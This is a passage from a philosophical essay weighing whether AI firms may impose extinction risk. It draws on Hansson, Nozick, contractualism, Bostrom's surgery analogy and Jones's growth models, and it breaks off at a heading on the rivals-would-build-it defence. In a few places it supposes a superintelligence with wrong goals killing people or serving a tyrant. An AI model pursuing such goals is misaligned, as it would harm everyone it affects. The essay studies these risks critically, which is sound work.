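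An example from Hansson supports Hinton. Suppose Hansson finds a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can still reasonably refuse, because his belief was good enough for putting the gun in a drawer but not for letting someone fire it at him. Not knowing the odds is a poor excuse for firing. Huang could reply that nobody has yet shown that there is a gun, but that dispute is about evidence rather than ethics.

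### The argument in steps

The comparison amounts to an argument with five premises:

1. Pulling the trigger creates a high risk of death.
2. The risk falls on people other than the one who pulls it.
3. Those people have not agreed to it.
4. The person holding the gun stands to gain.
5. Nothing forces the shot.

Pulling the trigger therefore wrongs the people at risk, even if the chamber turns out to be empty. Some philosophers have held that only an act's actual results determine whether it was right. Hansson tests this view with the example of an engineer who sends one very heavy load across a bridge without reinforcing it, knowing that there is a 50% chance of collapse. The bridge holds. On this view she acted rightly, which hardly anyone believes. The view is also no help to an engineer who has to decide before the load crosses. So if the industry builds superintelligence at a 10% risk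 and everyone survives, their survival won't show that the industry was right to go ahead.

According to the argument, the industry is reckless, meaning that it knowingly disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk to others. Estimates like Hubinger's help show that the industry knows about the risk, but they don't show that the risk is unjustifiable, which is why the other premises matter.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting the people involved in a risk into those who bear it, those who benefit and those who decide, and looking for troubling combinations. When someone plays Russian roulette on a stranger, the stranger bears the whole risk while the gunman decides and benefits. The roles overlap much more with AI, because the developers who decide also bear the risk, and everyone who bears it might benefit. But very few of the eight billion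 people at risk take part in the decision, and the founders and shareholders stand to gain far more than the rest.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the victim is already dying. Shooting at her is still wrong, because her remaining weeks are hers and a bullet does her no good. The case is different if the shot might also cure her. Many dying patients would accept a one-in-six chance of immediate death for a five-in-six chance of recovery, and the gunman would then be more like a surgeon, the analogy Nick Bostrom uses for AI. But a surgeon still asks for the patient's consent before operating, unless she is unconscious and can't wait.

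Now suppose the victim is healthy but also stands to gain. A gunman creeps up on a sleeping man, pulls the trigger once and, if the man survives, leaves ten million dollars by the bed. Some people would have accepted that bet, but the gunman still had no right to make it for them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) considered a system in which people may violate others' rights if they pay compensation, and three of his objections apply here.

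Some injuries can't be compensated, so a rule that permits harm only if the victim is compensated in effect forbids them. Death is the obvious example, and after extinction no one would be left to pay or be paid.

Compensation that leaves a victim no worse off is usually less than he would have demanded beforehand, so the person who acts first and pays later keeps all the profit from the exchange. An AI company that decides by itself how much of the gains to share is in that position. People might have agreed to bear some risk in return for a large stake in the results, but nobody has negotiated with them.

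Nozick's remaining objection is about fear. He imagines someone announcing that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month afraid, and if he then left your arm alone, you would get nothing for that fear. People who take the extinction estimates seriously are in the same position, because they have to live with the threat now, whether or not the catastrophe ever happens.

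A benefit to the person put at risk can sometimes justify imposing the risk without consent. Parents vaccinate a baby, who can't consent, because the vaccine protects the baby from a greater danger than it creates. The sleeping man's case is different because he is an adult whom the gunman could have woken and asked, and because a one-in-six chance of death is far too large for a stranger to accept on his behalf.

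Suppose instead that another gunman will fire if this one doesn't. The victim's chances are the same either way, so someone who cares only about consequences has little reason to object to the first man's shot. Most people would still hold him responsible for it. If he fires only because he can remove some bullets first, his shot is much easier to defend. An AI company that says it makes the race safer is making a similar claim. Whether AI companies are entitled to that defence depends on how far rivals would replace them.

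Russell has some sympathy for the companies' predicament. He believes that each of the leading chief executives wants to "disarm" but can't do so "unilaterally" because investors would fire them, and he says some have told him so privately. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), published in *Fortune*, adds that competitors would quickly take their place. But losing a job is a weak excuse for endangering someone's life, and we would not forgive a gunman who fired to keep his job. Russell directs his charge at governments, which can restrain all their companies at the same time.

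The last variation lowers the odds to one in a million. Firing such a gun at a stranger for fun would still be slightly wrong, while creating the same risk by driving to work is not, because there is a good reason for the journey. So low odds excuse an act only if it has some point. If the chance of extinction from AI were one in a million, each person's risk would be no higher than one that HSE considers broadly acceptable in a single year, and the roulette comparison would lose most of its force. It would keep some, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people still means an expected 8,000 deaths.

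### Rights and driving

Driving raises a problem for this argument. The natural explanation of why roulette is wrong is that people have a right not to be killed by others. Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be for imposing the risk to violate the right too. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, points out that such strong rights would also rule out mildly toxic pollution and aeroplanes flying overhead. If the principle rules out ordinary driving as well as building frontier AI, it gives no particular reason to stop the AI companies.

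Forbidding only acts that are *certain* to kill is no better. In *Absolutist AI*, a paper about building absolute prohibitions into AI systems, Barrington (2023) notes that this would allow far too much. For instance, it would allow Russian roulette.

An obvious solution is to set a probability below which the right no longer applies. Nozick thought a believer in rights couldn't adopt such a threshold because, in a passage Hansson quotes, that tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates someone's rights. If no harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why some probabilities should be too small. Hansson accepts that a small chance of a large harm differs from a small harm, but concludes that the theory of rights can't supply the threshold, so it has to come from outside the theory.

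That is a real difficulty for philosophers, but it does little to justify what AI companies are doing. Any plausible threshold for acceptable risk has to be high enough to allow driving and low enough to forbid Russian roulette. A 10% chance of death is close to the one-in-six chance in roulette, so we can be confident that it is above the threshold even if we are quite unsure where the threshold falls.

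Barrington objects to a threshold that treats every sufficiently small probability as zero, because it would make people indifferent between a tiny chance of killing one person and the same chance of killing a billion. He prefers to multiply the probability by the seriousness of the violation and round only the result. The risk from a trip to the supermarket then rounds to zero, but a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, with an expected toll of 800 million, doesn't on any reasonable scale.

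The other mistake is to judge each act separately. A killer could divide one certain death into many small risks, each below the threshold, and claim that every step was permissible. Barrington answers this by counting the risk the agent has already taken. This matters for AI because companies develop it one model at a time. If each of a hundred releases carried an independent 0.1% chance of extinction, each might look tolerable, but together they would carry a risk of about 9.5%.

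Rounding small risks to zero also has an odd result, which Barrington illustrates with a revolver of 100 chambers. Ronnie is aiming it at Amber, and he has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. There is a 1% chance that the bullet is in the first chamber, in which case firing kills Amber but holding fire lets many other people die. If the bullet is elsewhere, firing only frightens her. If Ronnie knew where the bullet was, he ought not to fire in either case. But if he doesn't know, and a 1% risk is small enough to round to zero, he ought to fire for the chance of saving many lives. On a view like this, a developer who was sure that superintelligence would kill people couldn't build it to save others, but one who thought the risk small enough could.

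### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own solution to the driving problem relies on reciprocity. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override that right. He then works out when they do by proposing a series of rules and correcting the flaws in each.

Weighing total benefits against total risks is inadequate, because it would let a factory endanger its neighbours as long as people elsewhere gained enough. Requiring each person to gain more than she risks from every activity is too strict, because she could then veto a stranger's car journey, which does nothing for her, and others could veto hers. But if everybody may drive, each person bears the danger from other cars and gains the freedom to use her own. People also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone may live near a factory whose product she never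 uses but buy from a distant factory whose neighbours use that product.

Hansson therefore considers the whole system of risks and benefits, which has to leave each person better off. He also requires the system to be fair, because in a society with a protected upper class and a lower class that does all the dangerous work, the workers might still be marginally better off than they would be outside society. In his view, nobody may expose another person to a risk unless it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

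A 10% risk of extinction does well by this standard in one respect, because it falls equally on rich and poor. But sharing this risk equally doesn't make it smaller for each person. Hansson describes a gas leak at a chemical factory, where the manager can either send in a repairman who will probably die or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. Venting keeps each neighbour's risk small, whereas a 10% risk of extinction exposes everyone to the full 10%.

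AI does worse on reciprocity. A pedestrian can become a driver, but almost nobody can respond to OpenAI's risk-taking by training a frontier model of their own. People would instead have to bear the risk in return for medicines, wealth or whatever else AI produces. That exchange satisfies Hansson's test only if each person's expected gain outweighs a one-in-ten chance of death and each person gets a fair share of the benefits. No existing arrangement guarantees such a share to a farmer in Malawi or to a translator who loses her job. Governments could create one, so the test could permit frontier development in the future, but hoping that the benefits will eventually reach people isn't enough to meet it.

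Hansson also requires a company to give sufficient reasons why a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, should bear the risk, whereas the standard approach in risk analysis only requires it to show that the risk as a whole is worth taking. Under his approach, an average gain to humanity doesn't justify the risk to Ms Smith if she doesn't gain herself.

Driving also differs in that a safety rule for cars applies to so many journeys that chance evens out, so a rule that lowers the expected number of deaths will almost certainly lower the actual number. Hansson points out that some disasters, such as nuclear war, are too large to even out in this way. Humanity gets one try at surviving the arrival of superintelligence, and if it fails, no later successes can offset the loss. An appeal to the long run therefore can't justify that gamble.

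### Contractualism and the two ways of judging a risk

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism begins from a similar thought about individuals. On his view, an act is right if it is justifiable to everyone, meaning that it is allowed by a principle no individual could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that people may object only on their own behalf, so nobody can add many small complaints together to outweigh one large one. If the choice is between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of people a mild headache, contractualists save Ann.

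When a policy puts people at risk, it is unclear what each person's complaint against it is. Contractualists can judge the policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows the result (*ex ante*) or by how people end up (*ex post*). The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view. Scanlon originally took the ex post view, but Rüger reports that Scanlon later changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

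Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection, so about a thousand are likely to die. Rüger supposes that a full, healthy life is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine then gives each child an expected value of 8, and the second gives each of them 9.99. Anyone who cared only about the interests of one child, whichever child it was, would choose the second. Frick concludes that the second vaccine is right, because the doctors can tell each child that they did what was best for that child.

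Contractualists who take the ex post view, which looks at outcomes, choose the first vaccine instead. With a million children, at least one will almost certainly die under the second, and that child's complaint about dying is far stronger than anyone's complaint about a leg.

#### The ex ante test applied to AI

Frick's reasoning could permit a surprisingly large risk. Let *L* be the value of a person's remaining life if frontier development stops, *G* its value if development proceeds and goes well, and *p* the chance that it kills everyone at once. If death counts as zero, proceeding improves her prospects when

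(1 − p) × G > L, or G / L > 1 / (1 − p).

| Chance that everyone dies | How much better life must be if AI goes well |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 16.7% (Russian roulette) | 20% |
| 25% | 33% |

A life 11% better isn't much to expect from a technology that might cure most diseases. If everyone could count on that, each person's prospects would improve, and an ex ante contractualist could justify exposing each of them to a 10% risk. The same reasoning would permit one round of Russian roulette with the sleeping man if the money made the rest of his life more than 20% better. Anyone who still condemns the gunman must think that the man's consent matters as well as his prospects.

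The table compares proceeding only with stopping, but Frick's principle requires people to choose the option that gives everyone better prospects than *every* alternative does. Slower development might deliver the same benefits a few years later at a lower risk. If it did, almost everyone would have better prospects under it, and the argument for proceeding would fail by the principle it relies on.

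Building frontier AI is also unlikely to improve everyone's prospects. A healthy ten-year-old with 70 years ahead of her loses seven expected years to a 10% risk, and she may gain little from AI medicine for decades. A patient with a year to live might gain a great deal. When interests conflict, ex ante contractualists favor the individual with the strongest claim. Suppose the girl gains nothing and a cure would give the patient 30 years. His claim is stronger than hers if AI that went well had more than about a 27% chance of curing him in time. The number of people on each side makes no difference, so one such patient could outweigh a billion children. This treats failing to cure him as equivalent to risking her life, which a contractualist need not accept, but the result is still uncomfortable for a theory meant to protect individuals.

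Rüger also objects with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and offers you a choice. He will either shoot at the one box with ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but leave those hostages with disfigured faces and lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, so that nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he disfigures 25. Frick's view then requires you to let him kill. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what you are required to do.

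This objection matters more for the milder catastrophes that Amodei's 25% includes than for extinction, where everybody knows who would die. If AI were going to kill a few hundred million people, the ex ante view could permit it for fairly modest gains to the rest, only because nobody could tell in advance who the victims would be.

#### The ex post test applied to AI

A 10% risk of extinction is harder to justify if we judge it by how each person fares in each possible outcome. If everyone dies, each person loses everything, and we can't answer her complaint by pointing to how well she would have lived if things had gone differently. Her complaint is also stronger than the complaint of anyone who missed out on a richer life because development stopped.

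But the vaccine is practically certain to kill some child, whereas on the assumed figure there is a 90% chance that AI kills nobody. A contractualist who gives the complaints of the dead full weight, however unlikely their deaths are, would forbid a one-in-a-billion risk as firmly as a one-in-ten risk, and would again face the problem of driving. One who discounts the complaints by 90% comes much closer to Frick's view, though she still needn't let a person's possible gains cancel out that person's possible death.

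Stopping may also lead to deaths. If AI would have cured certain diseases, some of the people who die of them after a halt have a complaint too. The strongest complaints on both sides are then about death, so comparing only the strongest ones won't settle whether to stop.

Aaron James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the general dilemma. Objections based on actual outcomes (ex post) threaten most public policies, since nearly all create some risk, while objections based on expected outcomes (ex ante) make it unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. James favours the ex ante view. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed. Contractualism on Justified Risk-Imposition*, argues that the ex post view is still tenable, and Rüger favours an amended version of it. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the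 harms people eventually suffer and the risks they live under. On his proposal, people could object to a 10% chance of extinction while they are still alive, and their objection would stand even if the catastrophe never came.

Compensation is a further problem for anyone who justifies a risk by the improved prospects of the people exposed to it. People often defend risky but useful activities partly by saying that victims will be compensated. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why society owes victims anything, because it has already justified the risk to them. Survivors of a lesser AI catastrophe would presumably still think they were owed compensation, even if their prospects had once looked good.

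## The case that the benefits justify the risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) likens building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because surviving roulette makes no one healthier, whereas people who survive the arrival of superintelligence might never fall seriously ill again. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

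Bostrom is an unlikely person to make this case, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger, and in earlier papers he stressed how much future generations would lose if humanity died out. He still takes the danger seriously. He is arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and against people who think that even a one-in-ten chance of extinction warrants an indefinite halt. One could equally maintain, he writes, that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

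The patient in his analogy has advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation she can expect to live for several more months, with a small risk of a fatal heart attack every day. She may die during surgery, but if she survives she gains many years in better health. Whether she should have the operation, and when, depends on how she feels about risk, how much better her life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

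Most people alive today have decades left to live rather than months, and a patient in that position would usually wait for a better surgeon. Surgery patients also have separate operations, whereas superintelligence would put all of humanity at risk at once. So the comparison with surgery doesn't settle much by itself, and Bostrom's case depends on his numbers.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares only two options: launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that risk stayed constant,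 people could expect to live for about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

Let *x* be the probability that launching kills everyone at once. By the same reasoning as in the ex ante test, launching raises each person's life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below about 97%. Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing remains unsolved and people gain only 20 years. The condition is then (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, which holds when *x* is below about 33%.

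Both limits are higher than any estimate from a serving chief executive. At those estimates the benefit doesn't need to be large, since a life 11% longer would make up for a 10% risk. Such a risk means 800 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from ordinary causes in 13 years.

Bostrom considers the 1,400-year figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent the accidents and infections that kill young people. If life after superintelligence were also better, so that each year was worth two of today's, the limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

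These calculations cover only people who already exist. For this paper, Bostrom adopts a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we do. He leaves for future work the *impersonal view*, which also counts the good of people who would exist only if humanity survives. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

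The simple model also treats the thousandth extra year of life as being worth as much as the first. Bostrom doubts that people value their lives this way. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot, though someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent to it. He therefore adds two corrections in later models. One discounts future years by 3% a year, so that a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as this year. The other makes people mildly averse to risk, to the degree that studies in health economics typically find. He uses these corrections mainly to work out when to launch, but his formulas also give the highest tolerable risk when the choice is between now and never:

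| How people value extra years | Limit if 60 years are left after a successful launch | Limit if 1,400 years are left |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 33% | 97% |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 15% | 44% |
| Discounted, with mild risk aversion | 11% | 35% |
| Discounted, with mild risk aversion, and life twice as good | 47% | 61% |

Discounting makes the largest difference because it gives the later centuries almost no weight. At 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 1.8 times as much as 40. At that rate, if superintelligence gives people 20 more years of ordinary quality, the risk is just worth taking at Hubinger's 10% but not at Amodei's 25%. So even on the person-affecting view, the benefits justify the risk only if people live very much longer or their lives become much better.

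### How much risk is prosperity worth?

Bostrom measures the benefits mostly in years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with money and asks what risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024.

In the first of his two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year that people use it. Society has to choose when to stop. Another year of AI is worth it as long as

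(value of a year of life) × (yearly risk) < (growth rate),

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at $40,000, so the multiple is about 6. Since 6 × 1% is less than 10%, society should start using the AI. But as people get richer they have more to lose by dying, and the multiple rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

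How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value to her of another dollar. In that case, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the same doubling cuts that value to a quarter, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If γ is 3, the doubling cuts the value to an eighth, and they should stop when the risk reaches about 2%.

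The answer is just as sensitive to the level of risk. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss from the first year is already 6 × 2% = 12%, more than the 10% gain, so nobody should start. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

His second model is closer to the choice about superintelligence because the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for each of four possible benefits.

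| What AI delivers if it goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and the yearly death rate halves | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, and the death rate halves | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth only a 7% risk because, with a γ of 2, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. If a year of an average American life is now worth 6 units, the limit is 7, so even unlimited wealth can't add more than one unit. An immediate and permanent move from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one-seventh, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the limit anyway. In Jones's example, that growth provides half the gain, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

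Longer lives raise the limit so much because that ceiling doesn't apply to them. Jones's model discounts the future by 2% a year, and one percentage point of that is the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. That gain alone offsets a 25% risk of extinction, however rich people already are. Jones explains that deaths prevented and deaths from extinction are "in the same units", whereas money has to be converted into well-being first.

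Jones finds the results for a γ of 1 unappealing because they imply that infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, and he notes that much of the economic literature uses higher values. At those values, prosperity alone doesn't justify a 10% risk, and 25% is far above the acceptable limit. If AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, both risks become acceptable, though 25% only barely. The defence therefore has to rely on medical advances, not on economic growth alone.

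The limits also differ from person to person. Poor people gain more from each extra dollar, so on Jones's model they should accept more risk than rich people. Bostrom likewise thinks that old, sick or poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than young, comfortable people, and that a society that prioritizes the worse off has a reason to hurry. But few of the people who decide how fast to build frontier AI are poor. On Jones's model, a billionaire would gain almost nothing from further growth, so one who takes the gamble for his own sake must be counting on a longer life.

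### What AI leaders promise

AI leaders appeal to medicine too. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), describes the central idea of Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a "country of geniuses in a data center" that could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. In the essay, Amodei suggests that the human lifespan might double to about 150 years. A person in her early thirties would then have about 120 years left instead of 40, and on Bostrom's simple model the limit on acceptable risk would be 67%. If she discounted the future at 3% a year, the limit would be 30%, only slightly above Amodei's own estimate of 25%, although his figure also covers outcomes milder than extinction.

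Elon Musk puts the chance of annihilation at around 20% and has said that a good outcome is likelier. Whether the gamble is justified also depends on how much better the good outcome is than what people would have had anyway. A dying patient might gladly accept an operation with a 20% risk of death, but nobody should accept that risk to have a mole removed.

Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that AI developers and investors acknowledge AI could be more important than electricity or the internet and also more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He argues in his paper that the benefits and dangers go together, because AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the same world where it transforms living standards. A company therefore can't count the full benefits of superintelligence while dismissing its dangers as science fiction, and a critic who thinks superintelligence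 is a fantasy can't use the high catastrophe estimates against the companies.

Häggström admires Amodei's openness about the dangers, which Amodei described in a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. But Häggström thinks ambition and the prospect of glory give Amodei a strong motive to believe that pressing ahead is right, and he worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei.

### People who don't exist yet

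Bostrom's model leaves out everyone who will never be born if humanity dies out. On the impersonal view, these people matter enormously because there could be so many of them. If humanity would otherwise flourish for 10,000 years, each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to losing 100 years of that future. On that view, bringing superintelligence forward by a decade or two would not justify adding even one point. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

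A participant in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way, and that if they had staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another participant replied that most people do put the living first. He cited a study in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest terms.

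Bostrom conceded in the discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it may form part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He also argued that governments act more as if only their present citizens mattered than as if all possible future people counted equally, since they spend far less on nuclear waste or climate change than on people alive now. That is probably true, but it supports giving future people a small weight rather than the zero weight in his model.

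The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made an objection that holds even if only existing people count. People alive today want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, so a calculation that includes only their own years of life ignores much of what they care about. In the paper, Bostrom argues that concern for children and grandchildren, which favours waiting, and concern for parents and grandparents, which favours haste, roughly cancel out. But no similar concern offsets the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that people have this wish and said that it belonged in the impersonal analysis he had "(lamely)" set aside.

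A small change to the launch-or-never model shows how much the wish could matter. Suppose that someone values humanity's survival as much as *k* extra years of her own life, and that humanity survives for certain if nobody launches. With *G* as her remaining life expectancy after a successful launch, launching is better for her only if

x < (G − 40) / (G + k).

In the modest case, where *G* is 60, the limit drops from 33% to 20% if she values humanity's survival as much as her own remaining 40 years (*k* = 40), and to 10% if *k* is 140. If *G* is 1,400, *k* would have to be 12,200 to bring the limit down to 10%. So a moderate concern for posterity defeats the argument if AI brings modest medical progress, but not if it brings near-immortality.

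Jones's results complicate the objection, since his model includes future generations. If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this higher figure holds only if a society that turns AI down now can never have those longer lives. If it could have them a century later, building AI now would extend lives only for the generations who would otherwise miss out, while extinction would prevent all later generations from existing.

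The impersonal view doesn't favour giving up superintelligence for good, either. Bostrom points out that humanity faces other threats that seem likely to grow, and that superintelligence might protect us from them. If those threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them, a one-off 10% risk of extinction from building it would equal the risk from about 105 years without it. Someone who cares about the very long run could accept that risk eventually, but would first try hard to reduce it.

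### Certain death for most people

Bostrom notes that his *x* can stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% another 1,400 years, the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. That is more than the 40 years expected without the launch, so the life expectancy test would favor a launch that almost anybody would call an atrocity.

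A deal that killed 97% of people by lot so that the rest could live much longer would be, to each individual who doesn't know her fate, exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. For anyone who cares at all about what comes afterwards, the deal is better, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild. So if the massacre is intolerable, the gamble with extinction looks even worse. By the same reasoning, a 10% risk of extinction corresponds to killing 800 million people by lot for the same benefit, and most people would presumably refuse that too.

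A defender could answer that the massacre leaves people unequal, because a few gain long lives through the deaths of the rest, whereas everyone fares the same in extinction. The disagreement is over whether to judge a risk by people's prospects or by how they end up. But if equality were the decisive difference, killing the surviving 3% would make things better, which nobody believes.

A better answer is that picking out people to kill is worse than developing a technology that might kill them, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Many moral theories draw some such distinction. But someone who relies on it has accepted that life expectancy doesn't settle whether an act is right. They must then justify the gamble on other moral grounds, because the simple model shows only when launching would lengthen the average life.

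Jones acknowledges that his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He says that many people feel the two are different, which could justify lower risk limits than his.

Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher than 97%. But survivors might be worse off than the dead if the superintelligence served a tyrant or kept people alive in misery. The model leaves out this possibility because its worst outcome is death, which it values at zero. If the bad outcome were as far below zero as 40 good years are above it, the limit in the modest case would drop from 33% to 20%.

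### The leap in lifespan

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could give people 1,400 years of life, which nobody has shown, and his model's result depends mostly on that assumption. He also assumes that everyone alive gets the treatment immediately after a successful launch, but an 85-year-old might die before it reached her, and a poor country might wait decades for it. If only half of humanity got the treatment and the rest lived out their 40 years, average life expectancy would be 720 years and the limit about 94%. In the modest case, the average would be 50 years and the limit 20%. Unequal access therefore weakens the argument substantially only if the gain in life expectancy is small.

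The value of such a long life is also debatable. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little, so most of the 1,400 years would count for little. Young people would then have the most to lose from a launch, since they haven't had their 70 years yet. Bostrom admits that this view would justify waiting significantly longer, but he rejects it. He thinks it appeals to people because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the deaths of friends, which successful medicine would largely prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

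That study is good evidence that very old people value being alive, but weak evidence about the ninth century of a life, which no one has experienced. Häggström doubts that ordinary people value such a long life nearly as highly as the model implies. He expects that if you asked someone what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, she would think the question mad. He rejects, as a form of paternalism, telling her that she is confused about her own interests and launching anyway. He also objects that Bostrom does not mention consent.

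An advocate of Bostrom's argument might reply that people have accepted dying at around 80 but would feel differently if a cure were available. Some surely would, but a defence that depends on what people would want after changing their minds is weaker than one that depends on what they want now, especially when being wrong would kill everyone.

In the version of the paper on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version he calls this "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

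### The wrong alternative

The launch-or-never model compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but few people who want to slow down want it never to be built. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually. Showing that launching now is better than never launching doesn't show that it is better than waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the people alive would die during a year's delay. If a year of safety research lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, waiting would save more lives in expectation than would be lost during the delay.

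Bostrom concedes this objection. He calls the simple model a starting point and spends most of the paper on models in which society can delay. In those models, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Jones also accepts that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling, and that his limits apply only once it can fall no further. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include a pause. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version, pausing is better in some cases.

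People might also get much of the medicine without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI, or research without AI, could produce treatments for ageing, and that this could considerably delay the best time to launch. Such treatments would also lower the acceptable risk, because the only benefits that count in favour of superintelligence are those people can't get more safely in another way. If other research could provide 10 of the 20 extra years in his modest case, the choice would be between 50 years and 60, and the highest acceptable risk would drop from 33% to 17%. If it could provide 1,000 of the 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk would drop from 97% to 29%.

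Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström considers such caveats a way to avoid responsibility, because the paper reads as an argument for speed and Bostrom chose to publish this half of the analysis first. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor as a general case for acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom replied that this was plausible.

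It is also harder to quote on behalf of a particular company, because the 1,400 years, or the 20, would come from superintelligence whoever built it. If OpenAI would cure the same diseases a few months later, Anthropic can claim credit only for curing them those few months sooner. If a company excuses its share of the risk by saying that its rivals would create the same danger without it, it has to admit that they would also create most of the same benefits.

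## The case that rivals would build it anyway

Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet". In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its models to behave, the company acknowledges that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and that it is developing AI anyway. It argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who care less about safety.

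This defence holds that the danger would be greater if the careful company stayed out. It starts from *replaceability*, the claim that if one actor abstained, another would do the same thing, so abstaining would change little. The defence doesn't depend on how large AI's benefits are, so even someone who wished that nobody would ever build superintelligence could accept it.

### Anthropic's reasons

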